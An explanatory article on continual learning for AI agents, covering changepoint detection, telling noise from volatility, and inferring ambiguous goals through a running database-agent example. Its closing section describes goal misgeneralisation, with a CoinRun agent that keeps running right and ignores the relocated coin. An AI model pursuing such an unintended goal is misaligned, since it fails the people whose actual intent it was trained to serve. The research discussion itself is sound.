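# Continual learning under ambiguous goals and changing rules, and how to test for it

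## What does it mean to keep learning when goals are ambiguous and rules change?

Continual learning, or lifelong learning, is the ability of an AI system to improve from a sequence of experiences while people are using it, without losing earlier knowledge that still applies. Most AI systems in use in 2026 learned mainly before release, when a developer trained a model on a very large body of data. Continual learning happens after release, when the system is used by a particular company or person that its training data never covered. It is harder when nobody has told the system exactly what they want, and harder still when the rules of its environment change without notice.

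### An agent, a database and a vague request

An agent is an AI system that acts in an environment over several steps and sees the results. Picture one that a company sets to work on an unfamiliar database of customers, orders and prices, stored in tables with unhelpful names. The agent sends queries, reads what comes back and answers a manager's questions. One morning the manager asks for "our best customers" and doesn't say what "best" means. A few weeks later an engineer renames the tables, and nobody tells the agent. (The example borrows from a real test, by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, in which a database changes its layout halfway through a run of questions.)

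The environment is everything outside the agent, including the manager, the engineer and the database. The environment rules, which papers also call the dynamics, determine the result of each action. They include which table names work and whether the price column holds dollars or cents. The agent's world model is its own account of those rules, which it uses to predict results. For example, the world model might be "orders are in table t4, and prices are in cents".

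In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, the agent's goal is usually to get as much reward as possible over time. Reward is a number that scores how well things went. In the office, the agent gets no such number. The closest equivalent is whether the manager finds its answer useful, which the agent can only partly observe.

The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 piece of journalism in Transformer, explains that each weight controls how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. Developers freeze the weights when they deploy a frontier model, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them.

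### Rules, goals and readings of goals

Suppose the agent's list of best customers turns out to be useless. The rules may have changed, so that the table the agent used no longer holds current orders. The goal may have changed, because last month the manager cared about revenue and this month cares about customers who might leave. Or nothing may have changed, and the agent misread the goal from the start, ranking customers by total spending when the manager meant the ones who keep coming back.

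An agent needs to respond differently to a changed rule, a changed goal, and a misread goal. If a rule changes, the agent needs to run new queries, but the meaning of "best" stays the same. If the goal changes, it needs a new ranking, but everything it knows about the tables still holds. If it misread the goal, it also needs a new ranking, and every earlier answer based on that misreading is now in doubt, which isn't the case when the goal changes.

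Some of these faults are also harder to detect than others. A query that uses a renamed table's old name produces an error message at once. The migration (a restructuring of the database) in *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) renames tables, splits columns, and introduces soft deletes, which mark a row as deleted but leave it in the table. An old query that ignores the mark can still run and return the wrong count. A misread goal may leave no trace in the database, because only the manager knows what was meant.

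Researchers call a change virtual drift if the old lesson still holds but needs an addition, and real drift if the old lesson has become false. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that earns a reward for touching a certain object. Introducing a different object that the robot should leave alone is virtual drift, while punishing the robot for touching the original object is real drift. For the database agent, a new table of refunds would be virtual drift. A price column that switches from dollars to cents would be real drift, and so would a manager who starts to penalise answers she used to like. The first of these changes the rules and the second changes the goal, so calling a change real drift doesn't specify which of the two has changed.

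*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives an older classification, which sorts problems by the scope of the change and by what causes it. The cause matters because it can be the agent itself. If an agent gives a manager a list ranked by spending every week, the manager may come to think of "best" in those terms.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, describe a change by what changes, how it unfolds over time, and how visible it is to the agent. In a fixed environment, more experience usually provides more evidence about the same thing. Their main point is that once the environment can change, a past observation may be useful, out of date or misleading, and it can become useful again if the old conditions return. Deleting everything old is therefore a poor general response to change. If the engineer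 reverses the renaming, for example, the notes that the agent threw away are correct again.

### Unstated, underspecified and shifting goals

One kind of ambiguous goal is an unstated goal, where the agent gets no request and has to infer what counts as success from rewards or from what people do. The database agent would have an unstated goal if it saw only a score after each answer, with no explanation of what the score was for.

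The manager's request is underspecified: she did say something, but it fits several outcomes. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, use the term for a database request with several plausible interpretations that lead to different queries. Their example is "rank the products", which leaves out both the criterion and the direction. They also show why a right answer is weak evidence that an agent understood the request. In October 2026 they gave an agent built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 171 such requests and let it put questions to a simulated user. It got 74.3% of the answers right, against 22.8% with no chance to ask. Yet on average it identified only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities that annotators had marked in each request. So some of the correct answers rested on guesses that happened to match what the user meant, and the same habit would fail with a user who meant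 something else. (The researchers had kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had every clarification, so plain inability to write the query explains little of the gap.)

A goal can change and still be clear at every moment. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and Expected, 2025) tests this case with 2,835 task sequences in which simulated customers change what they want mid-dialogue. It reported in October 2025 that GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the shifts in airline booking and a Gemini model from 48.6%. Both models are old now, but the gap is still instructive because the usual success rates did not show it.

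The agent's options differ in each case. One good question may settle an underspecified request, if somebody is there to answer it. When the goal is unstated and there is nobody to ask, the agent has to experiment. When the goal shifts, even a confirmed reading can go out of date, because the manager's honest answer from March may be wrong by June. The cases can also overlap, as when a manager who has changed her mind asks for "the best ones again, please", which is underspecified and also reflects a shifted goal.

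### Where a system can keep what it learns

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort learning systems by where adaptation happens. They measure time in turns and sessions. A turn is one exchange of input and output, and a session is a run of turns that share one context window, the text the model takes in at once.

At the level called CL1, also known as in-context learning, an agent accumulates information in its context window and loses it when the session ends. An agent that finds out at ten o'clock that orders are in table t4 can use that fact at eleven if the session is still open, but not in the next session.

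At CL2 the system writes to an external store, such as a file of notes, and reads it back in later sessions. The weights stay fixed here too. The memory features of commercial chatbots belong at this level. What the system writes lasts until a person or the system edits it.

CL3 covers changes to the system's own parameters that respond to experience and persist across sessions. These are mainly changes to the weights, but changes to how the parts of a system fit together also count. When the paper was written, it described modifying weights after deployment as an area of active research, whereas the first two levels were already in wide use. CL3 excludes new versions from the developer and one-off retraining by a user, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience.

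A system with none of these mechanisms is "frozen". The difference is easy to state formally. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$, including whatever context, notes and weights it has. Its output to an input $x$ comes from the distribution

$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x).$$

In a frozen system, $z$ keeps its starting value, so the same question always draws from the same distribution of answers. Learning changes $z$, so the manager may get a different answer on Friday than she got on Monday. A system can also combine levels, as an assistant does when it uses both its current conversation and its saved notes.

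Notes are easy to write and easy for a person to read, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out, but they help only when the agent retrieves them. Storing a lesson in the weights lets it carry over to many tasks but risks interfering with older ones. *Physical AI* (2026) suggests finding where an improvement is stored by clearing the context, removing the records or restoring the old weights, then checking whether the improvement remains.

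Longer storage can be worse because it also preserves errors. After the engineer renames a table, the old name disappears from the context window when the session closes, but a copy in a notes file can cause mistakes in later sessions until something corrects it.

Not everyone would call all of this learning. Transformer holds that learning is fundamentally the updating of weights, and that a deployed model with a database of notes can't really learn from its mistakes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language-model agents more broadly, as using experience and feedback to update the weights, the lasting state of the harness, or both. The harness is the software around the model that keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The broader definition seems better for judging adaptation, since the manager has no reason to care where a correction is stored. The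 narrower one does raise a real uncertainty about how far notes can substitute for a change in the network.

### Learning as something that never finishes

Much of reinforcement learning treats learning as the search for a solution. An agent that has mastered Go, for example, can stop learning because the game doesn't change. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) contrast Go with problems in which "the best agents never stop learning".

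To make "never stop" exact, they need something for an agent to stop on. They fix a set of base agents, $\Lambda_B$, which they call the basis. For the database, each base agent could be one fixed guess at the table layout combined with one fixed meaning of "best". Learning is then a matter of switching between base agents as the history of actions and observations grows. An agent *reaches* the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like one single base agent for ever after. Now take all the agents that such switching can produce, and let $\Lambda^*$ be the ones that perform best in the given environment. The problem is continual if

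$$\text{for every } \lambda^* \in \Lambda^*:\quad \lambda^* \text{ never reaches } \Lambda_B.$$

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that switches at random, with probability 0.001, among ten small worlds. The worlds have the same squares but different walls and rewards, and the agent gets no sign of which one it is in. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. In one version, every new result moved the estimates by a constant fraction. The other shrank that fraction towards zero, so it eventually stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward, which the researchers call unsurprising.

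Given the basis above, a database that changes once doesn't satisfy the definition, because the best agent relearns the layout and then stops learning. The problem is continual in this sense only if the database or the manager keeps changing. Any practical test is finite, so it can show that an agent relearned something, but not that it would keep doing so indefinitely.

The definition also depends on the choice of basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside one special case, a continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that any definition of this kind needs a reference point, and that in practice the available hardware and the network's design narrow the choice. The choice of basis also affects the dispute over notes and weights. If each base agent is one setting of a language model's weights, together with everything the model does with its context and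 notes, then a model with fixed weights never switches between base agents and is not a continual learner. The same model can count as a continual learner if each base agent is instead a fixed way of answering questions, as long as new experience keeps changing how the model answers.

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) observe that the field still has no consensus definition. They argue that if learning has to continue, no fixed way of acting can be best, so it makes little sense to train an agent and then grade the finished product. They would instead judge the agent's behaviour, treating all past experience as training and all future experience as the test. Their proposed measure is how much better the agent would have done, in the situations it actually met, if it had changed its choices in some systematic way. They accept that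 this can't straightforwardly rank two agents, because each will have met different situations.

### Stability and plasticity

An agent that keeps learning has to retain what is still useful (stability) and be able to change (plasticity), and more of one can mean less of the other. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) calls this tension a dilemma and notes that it is prominent in continual learning research.

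After the renaming, the database agent should drop the old table names but keep the fact that prices are in cents and what it has learned about the manager. An agent with too much stability keeps querying tables that no longer exist, while one with too much plasticity rewrites its whole account of the database after a single odd result, which may have been a typing error. No fixed balance between the two is right in general, because the right amount of change depends on how much of the world has changed, which the agent doesn't know.

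In neural networks, the two failures are called catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, and each has its own causes. Experiments also show the trade-off. *Physical AI* cites results from LIBERO, a set of robot task sequences, in which simply training on one task after another could beat methods designed for lifelong learning at transferring skills to new tasks, but retained the old tasks less well. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether the experimenter reports transfer or retention.

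The dilemma remains even when the weights are fixed. Asawa and colleagues found that leading systems often kept relying on early, mistaken assumptions about a task even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

### Why a high score says little about learning

Most tests of AI systems consist of separate tasks with nothing carried over between them, so a score measures what the system could already do when the test began. Suppose one agent correctly answers nine in ten questions about the database, from the first day to the last, because its model is good at guessing table layouts. Another starts at three in ten and ends at eight. The first has the higher score, but its record gives no evidence of learning. Asawa and colleagues point out that a strong system can earn a high reward without learning, so they also compare each system with itself after its experience is removed.

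A rising score is better evidence, but it can also mislead, because the later questions may be easier. An agent may also recall every fact it has stored without acting on any of them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires more than recall. The improvement must survive delay and interference, carry over to cases the agent hasn't met, and stay open to revision when the world changes. Separate tasks in a fixed environment can't test whether an agent revises what it has learned, because old lessons never become false there.

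## How can an agent tell a changed rule from bad luck?

A query that the database agent has used for weeks fails. If the server was briefly busy, the agent should send the query again. If the engineer changed the database, the query will keep failing until the agent rewrites it. The agent can't tell which happened from one failure, so it needs a run of results. Statisticians have studied how to interpret such runs since the 1950s.

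### Updating on a run of failures

Suppose the agent reaches the database through a tool that succeeds 90% of the time under the old rule and 20% of the time once the rule has changed. The agent also needs a hazard rate, which is the chance that the rule changes at any one step, before the result of that step comes in. Let the hazard rate $h$ be 2%, and let $p$ be the probability that the change has already happened. Before each call, that probability rises a little, because the rule might have changed just now:

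$$p' = p + (1-p)\,h.$$

Then the result arrives. A failure has a probability (its likelihood) of 0.8 under the new rule and 0.1 under the old one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$p_{\text{after failure}} = \frac{0.8\,p'}{0.8\,p' + 0.1\,(1-p')}.$$

If the agent starts certain that the old rule holds, $p'$ is 0.02 at the first call. A failure raises that probability to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%. The agent then uses 14% as the new $p$ when it repeats the calculation after the next call.

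| Failures in a row | Probability of a change, hazard rate 2% | Probability of a change, hazard rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 60% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 37% |
| 4 | 99% | 82% |

Successes are evidence too, with a likelihood of 0.2 if the rule has changed and 0.9 if it hasn't. At the 2% hazard rate, one success after two failures would lower the probability that the rule has changed from 60% to about 26%.

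After the same three failures, an agent with the 2% hazard rate should be fairly sure that the rule has changed, while an agent with the 0.1% rate should still think bad luck more likely. How quickly an agent should revise its beliefs therefore depends on how often the rule changes, which the agent also has to learn.

The calculation also assumes that each call provides independent evidence. If an agent sends the same misspelled query three times, the three failures count as one piece of evidence, so the agent would be wrong to put the chance of a changed rule at 93%.

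### When the new rule is unknown

The example assumed that the agent knew the tool's success rate after the change, which it would rarely know in practice. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives an algorithm that detects changepoints, the moments when the process behind the data abruptly changes, without needing that rate in advance. The algorithm tracks the run length, which is the number of steps since the last change. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, and for each one it predicts the next result using only the data from that run.

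Write $r$ for the run length, $\pi^{(r)}$ for the probability that this run length gave to the latest result, and $H$ for the hazard rate. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each run length by $\pi^{(r)}$ and splits the product in two. A share $1-H$ goes to the run continuing:

$$P(r_t = r_{t-1}+1,\; x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1},\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi^{(r)}\,(1-H).$$

The algorithm assigns the remaining share $H$ to a run length of zero, adding up the contributions from every earlier run length. It then divides each value by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The hazard rate can also vary with the time since the last change, which would suit a database that the engineer updates every Monday.

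An agent detects a change somewhat more slowly when it doesn't know the new rule. If it treats every success rate as equally likely after a change, the probability that the rule has changed after three failures, at the 2% hazard rate, is about 86% instead of 93%.

Adams and MacKay ran the algorithm on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of daily returns from the Dow Jones share index, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length fell to zero at about the points where the measurements visibly jumped. The predictions also became less certain right after each jump, as they should when only a few results are relevant. Adams and MacKay demonstrated that the method runs on real sequences, but they set the hazard rates by hand and did not report how often the algorithm raised a false alarm.

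Their model also assumes that the rule after a change is unrelated to the rule before it, so if the engineer reverses the renaming, the algorithm relearns the old table name from scratch.

### False alarms and delay

At some point the agent has to stop revising a probability and act, for example by checking the table names again. Waiting for stronger evidence avoids many needless actions, but it also means the agent will keep using a broken query for longer.

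An agent might declare a change after a fixed number of failures in a row. For the tool above, with success rates of 90% and 20%, the average waiting times are as follows.

| Failures required | Calls until a false alarm, if nothing has changed | Calls until detection, after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 7.2 |

Requiring one more consecutive failure makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays detection by roughly two calls. That trade-off is worthwhile, but counting streaks ignores useful evidence. Two failures, a success and two more failures suggest that the rule may have changed, yet the success resets the count.

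The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method in 1954, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean explain that older control charts judged each observation alone, whereas Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total and signals when the total grows too large. In the version that uses likelihoods, each result $x_t$ adds the logarithm of how much better the new rule explains it:

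$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log_2 \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{new rule})}{P(x_t \mid \text{old rule})}\right).$$

Here a failure adds 3 points and a success subtracts about 2.2. The alarm goes off at 9, so three failures in a row trigger it, as do four failures with a success in the middle. The total can't fall below zero. Without that floor, a hundred successes would leave the total at −217, and the tool would have to fail more than 70 times in a row to bring it back to zero.

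CUSUM needs no hazard rate, but someone has to choose its threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) adds that if the time of the change is unknown but not random, the probability of a false alarm has no clear meaning, so statisticians use the average time until a false alarm instead. In 1971 Gary Lorden asked which procedure has the shortest worst-case delay among all those that keep this average above a given level. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, recounts his proof that CUSUM approaches the best possible performance as false alarms become very rare. Later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by his criterion, which is pessimistic because it assumes that the results just before the change were the least helpful possible.

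A small change is hard to detect whatever the threshold. After a drop from 90% to 20%, each call adds about 2 points to the CUSUM total on average, and the total reaches the threshold in about five calls. After a drop from 90% to 80%, each call adds only about 0.06 points on average, and reaching the same threshold takes more than a hundred calls. An agent may therefore work with a slightly degraded tool for a long time before it has good reason to suspect a change.

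### Learning how often the world changes

In the Bayesian calculation, the hazard rate is an assumption about how often changes happen, and experience can correct it. *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) extended earlier models to infer the hazard rate from the data along with the changes themselves. Engineers often treat the rate as a sensitivity setting instead, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) does.

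The hazard rate is hard to estimate when changes are rare, because the agent sees few examples. An agent that has seen one change in a thousand calls can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate lies between about 0.003% and 0.56%. An agent new to a database has even less evidence, so its early judgements about change will depend mostly on the rate it assumed at the start.

People face the same problem, and psychologists have measured how they handle it. The usual model of such learning has a learning rate, $\alpha$, which sets how far one outcome moves an estimate:

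$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \alpha \times (\text{outcome} - \text{old estimate}).$$

A small $\alpha$ averages over a long history and suits a stable world. A large one follows recent results and suits a volatile world. (Volatility is how fast or how often the underlying rule changes, and the hazard rate is one way to express it.)

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people adjust $\alpha$ in this way. Eighteen volunteers chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers did the volatile phase first. Learning rates fitted to each person's choices were higher in the volatile phase. The average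 rates were within one standard error of those from a Bayesian learner that estimated volatility as it went along. In a second experiment, also with 18 people, brain scans showed that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, rose with the estimated volatility when people saw the outcome of a choice.

The learning rate can also jump after a single surprise. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses a model in which

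$$\alpha_t = \Omega_t + (1-\Omega_t)\,\tau_t,$$

where $\Omega_t$ is the probability that a change has just occurred and $\tau_t$ reflects how uncertain the current estimate already was. If a change is certain, $\alpha_t$ is 1 and the old estimate disappears. If $\Omega_t$ is 0.6 and $\tau_t$ is 0.1, then $\alpha_t$ is 0.64, so the latest outcome counts for nearly two thirds of the new estimate.

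### Separating noise from change

A learner that reacts strongly to every surprise will do badly in a noisy world. Yu and Dayan (2005) therefore distinguished two kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*. Expected uncertainty comes from the known unreliability of a familiar situation, such as using a tool that has always failed on 10% of calls. Unexpected uncertainty arises when a large change in the environment produces results that strongly violate expectations. They proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with the chemical acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with norepinephrine.

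Yu and Dayan did not run a new experiment. They simulated a learner that sees several coloured arrows and predicts on which side a target will appear. Only one colour is informative, and that colour changes without notice. In three blocks of 200 trials, the informative arrow was wrong 1%, 30% and then 15% of the time. The simulated learner followed the changes well, with occasional false alarms, mostly when the arrow was unreliable. It concluded that the informative colour had changed when

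$$\text{NE} > \frac{\text{ACh}}{0.5 + \text{ACh}}.$$

ACh (acetylcholine) stands for the learner's estimate of the chance that the arrow is wrong, and NE (norepinephrine) for its doubt that it is following the right colour. If the learner estimates that the arrow is wrong 1% of the time, it abandons its current view once its doubt reaches about 2%, but if the estimate is 30%, the doubt has to reach 37.5%. So a learner that is used to noise needs more evidence before it changes its view.

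Halving the simulated norepinephrine made the learner keep relying on a colour that no longer worked, and halving the acetylcholine made it mistake ordinary errors for changes. Yu and Dayan compared the model with earlier drug studies, including one in which rats with raised norepinephrine noticed sooner that the useful cues in a maze had changed. They cautioned that such rats would not learn faster in general. The untreated rats were slow because they acted as if the rules rarely change, which is normally true. *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, a later drug study of 128 healthy volunteers, gives some support to the chemical part of the theory, but the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is useful even if that part is wrong.

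Behrens and colleagues varied volatility while keeping noise nearly constant, so their experiment couldn't show whether people can tell the two apart. Telling them apart is hard because both make outcomes more variable but call for opposite responses. In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, Piray and Daw (2021) argued that a learner has to estimate volatility and noise, which they call stochasticity, together. The order of the outcomes helps because volatility makes successive outcomes more alike and noise makes them less alike, as *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* explains. The agent should expect ten failures scattered over a hundred calls to its tool, but ten in a row point to a change.

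People vary in how well they tell a changed rule from bad luck. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, gave 70 participants a choice task in which noise and volatility varied independently. They learned faster when volatility was high, but didn't consistently learn more slowly when noise was high. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, tested 2,532 people, who moved a bucket to catch coins dropped by a hidden bird. On average, they learned faster when volatility was high and more slowly when noise was high, but 349 of them reliably treated noise as change, and 315 treated change as noise.

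The instructions may explain part of the difference. Fang and Piray told their participants that the bird moved and that the wind blew the coins about, so they knew from the start that there were two causes. Pulcu and Browning studied what happens when nobody labels the causes. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks differed in other ways too. An agent at work would usually not be told the causes.

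### When every hypothesis is wrong

Pulcu and Browning also removed parts of a Bayesian model of the task. A version that couldn't represent changes in noise treated them as volatility and sped up its learning when it should have slowed down. A version that couldn't represent changes in volatility made the reverse mistake. Both versions applied the rules of probability correctly, but they were what statisticians call misspecified, because the true explanation was not among those they could represent.

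The same thing can happen to the database agent. Suppose the engineer has withdrawn the agent's access to the refunds table, so every query about refunds fails and every other query succeeds. The agent considers only its two familiar hypotheses, a working tool that succeeds 90% of the time and a broken one that succeeds 20% of the time. It first treats them as equally likely, then makes 40 calls, half of them about refunds.

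It sees 20 failures and 20 successes. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the broken tool by 8, and each success multiplies them by 2/9. Together they give

$$\left(8 \times \tfrac{2}{9}\right)^{20} \approx 99{,}000$$

to one. The agent is now almost certain that the tool succeeds 20% of the time, although it has just watched it succeed half the time.

Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Bayes' rule divides belief among the hypotheses on the list, and the shares have to add up to one even if all the hypotheses predict badly. With enough data, nearly all the belief ends up on the hypothesis $q$ with the smallest divergence from the true distribution $p$:

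$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For a tool that succeeds half the time, the divergence is 0.32 for the "broken" hypothesis and 0.74 for the "working" one. Both hypotheses are wrong, but the agent favors "broken" because it fits the data better, and more data of the same kind will only make the agent more confident in it.

An agent can expose the problem with a predictive check, which compares what happened with what its preferred model predicts. A tool with a 20% success rate should succeed about 8 times in 40 calls. The chance of 20 or more successes is about 2 in 100,000, so an agent that sees 20 has strong grounds to reject the model, even though the data favour that model over its only rival by 99,000 to one.

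The failed check doesn't show what is true instead. The agent might add a hypothesis that the tool succeeds at random half the time, which would pass the check but still be wrong. To find the real fault, the agent has to compare queries about refunds with the rest. If failures were random, the chance of a perfect split between the two groups would be about one in a trillion. But the agent or its designer has to think of that comparison first. Adams and MacKay's algorithm has the same limit. It could allow for any success rate after a change, but if its only data are successes and failures, it can't learn that the result depends on which table is queried.

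Running more checks also raises the risk of false alarms. If an agent sorts its calls by hour, length, user and table, some of the groups will look odd by chance. A pattern as extreme as the refunds one would still be convincing after millions of such comparisons, but a weaker one might not be. Predictive checks therefore bring back the trade-off between false alarms and delay.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reserves the highest of its three levels of world modelling for systems that revise the model itself. A system needs that level when its predictions keep failing systematically and replanning within the same model doesn't help. Yu and Dayan pointed out earlier that a richer model can turn unexpected uncertainty into expected uncertainty. For example, an agent that has lost access to a table once can include that possibility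 next time. But its list of hypotheses is always finite, and some changes will fall outside it.

### Evidence the agent never collects

Every method so far needs results, and an agent partly chooses which results it gets. Suppose an agent decides that its tool has broken and switches to a slower backup that succeeds 60% of the time. A week later, the engineer repairs the original tool. Because the agent no longer calls that tool, everything it sees is equally likely whether or not the repair happened, so its belief doesn't change under Bayes' rule.

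In *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), the delay before detection shrinks as an information number $I_\pi$ grows. $I_\pi$ is the average evidence of a change that each step provides when the agent follows policy $\pi$, its way of choosing actions. It is large if the agent calls the original tool, but if the agent calls only the backup, $I_\pi$ is zero for changes to the original tool and the delay has no limit.

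The agent will notice if the backup gets worse, because it uses the backup every day, but it won't notice if something it has abandoned gets better. This also makes false alarms more harmful. An agent that acts on three failures in a row will wrongly judge a working tool to be broken about once in 1,110 calls. If it tries the tool again later, the mistake does little harm, but if it never does, it permanently loses a good tool because of one unlucky streak. Predictive checks won't catch the mistake, because the agent's predictions about the backup keep coming true.

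An agent can use a hazard rate to decide when to try a broken tool again. If repairs are as likely as breakdowns and the rate is 2% per call, the chance that a repair has happened reaches 50% after about 35 calls to the backup and 87% after 100. At a rate of 0.1%, it is only about 10% after 100 calls. An agent that writes "the tool is broken" in a notes file won't become less sure of this over time unless it also records the date and takes it into account.

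*Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the conflict between using information and gathering it with a gambler who faces several slot machines. An agent using a backup tool faces the same conflict when it decides whether to retry the original. If the original is still broken, trying it once instead of the backup loses 0.4 of a success on average. If the original works again and the agent keeps using the backup because it doesn't know, it loses an average of 0.3 of a success on every call, or 30 successes over the next hundred calls.

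*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combines the run-length calculation with Thompson sampling to choose among options whose payoffs switch. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each option from the agent's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. As an unseen change becomes more likely, the agent grows less certain about a neglected option, so its draws for that option vary more. Sometimes that option gets the highest draw, and the agent tries it again.

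How much an agent should explore also depends on what a trial can damage. A query that only reads data can be repeated with little risk. Testing whether the delete command still requires confirmation could erase the company's records, so an agent would do better to ask the engineer.

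## How can an agent learn when nobody has said exactly what is wanted?

The database agent can test its tool repeatedly, but it can't learn what the manager meant by "our best customers" by running queries. It has to infer that from what she says and does. It can use the method for detecting a changed rule here too, assigning probabilities to the goals she might have.

### Probabilities over goals

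The best customers might be the ones who spend the most (the spending reading) or the ones who keep coming back (the loyalty reading). If $\theta$ stands for a candidate goal, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The agent multiplies the two numbers on the right for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

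Suppose the agent starts at 50% for each reading. A manager who cares about spending would say "best customers" 35% of the time, and one who cares about loyalty only 15%, because she would more often say "regulars". Her request moves the agent to 70% for spending and 30% for loyalty. The agent sends a list ranked by spending, and she crosses out a customer who placed one huge order and never returned. If the chance of that correction is 5% under the spending reading and 60% under the loyalty reading, the probability of loyalty rises to 84%. Later the agent sees her open a report on repeat orders. The chance of her doing so is 20% under spending and 50% under loyalty, so the probability of loyalty rises to about 93%.

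The weak point is the likelihoods, because they describe a person and the agent has to guess them. A common assumption is that people usually choose actions that serve their goals but sometimes slip:

$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(a,\theta)\big).$$

$Q(a,\theta)$ measures how well action $a$ serves goal $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If $\beta$ is zero, her actions are random and the agent learns nothing about her goal from them. If the agent sets $\beta$ too high, one accidental click can outweigh a month of evidence.

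### The same behaviour can fit many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, instead of finding the behaviour that maximises a given reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a central difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb gives the agent a single answer but adds no evidence about what the person wanted.

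*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) uses Amin and Singh's distinction between two sources of this ambiguity. First, some rewards differ only in form. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so confusing the two versions does no harm. Second, some rewards agree in every situation the agent has seen but call for different behaviour elsewhere, so an agent that confuses them may behave badly in a new situation.

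More data of the same kind won't resolve the harmful ambiguity. If all the big spenders are also regulars, the manager is equally likely to call them whether the goal is to reach big spenders or regulars, so even a thousand such calls won't change the probability of either reading. The agent would learn more from seeing whether the manager calls one customer who has placed a single enormous order.

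An agent can sometimes arrange such a case. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, analysed an agent that works with a partner without knowing the reward they share. They showed that the agent can learn the reward efficiently when its behaviour has a large effect on how their environment responds to the partner. The database agent might put a one-time big spender and a modest regular on a short list and see whom the manager calls. But her choice could mislead the agent about her goal if she calls the big spender because she wrongly believes he is a regular.

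### A skill that survived and a goal that didn't

Training with a correct reward can leave the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this in experiments, most famously with CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the character could reach.

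The trained agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but it pursues a goal its designers did not intend. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward gave no evidence of which was intended. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

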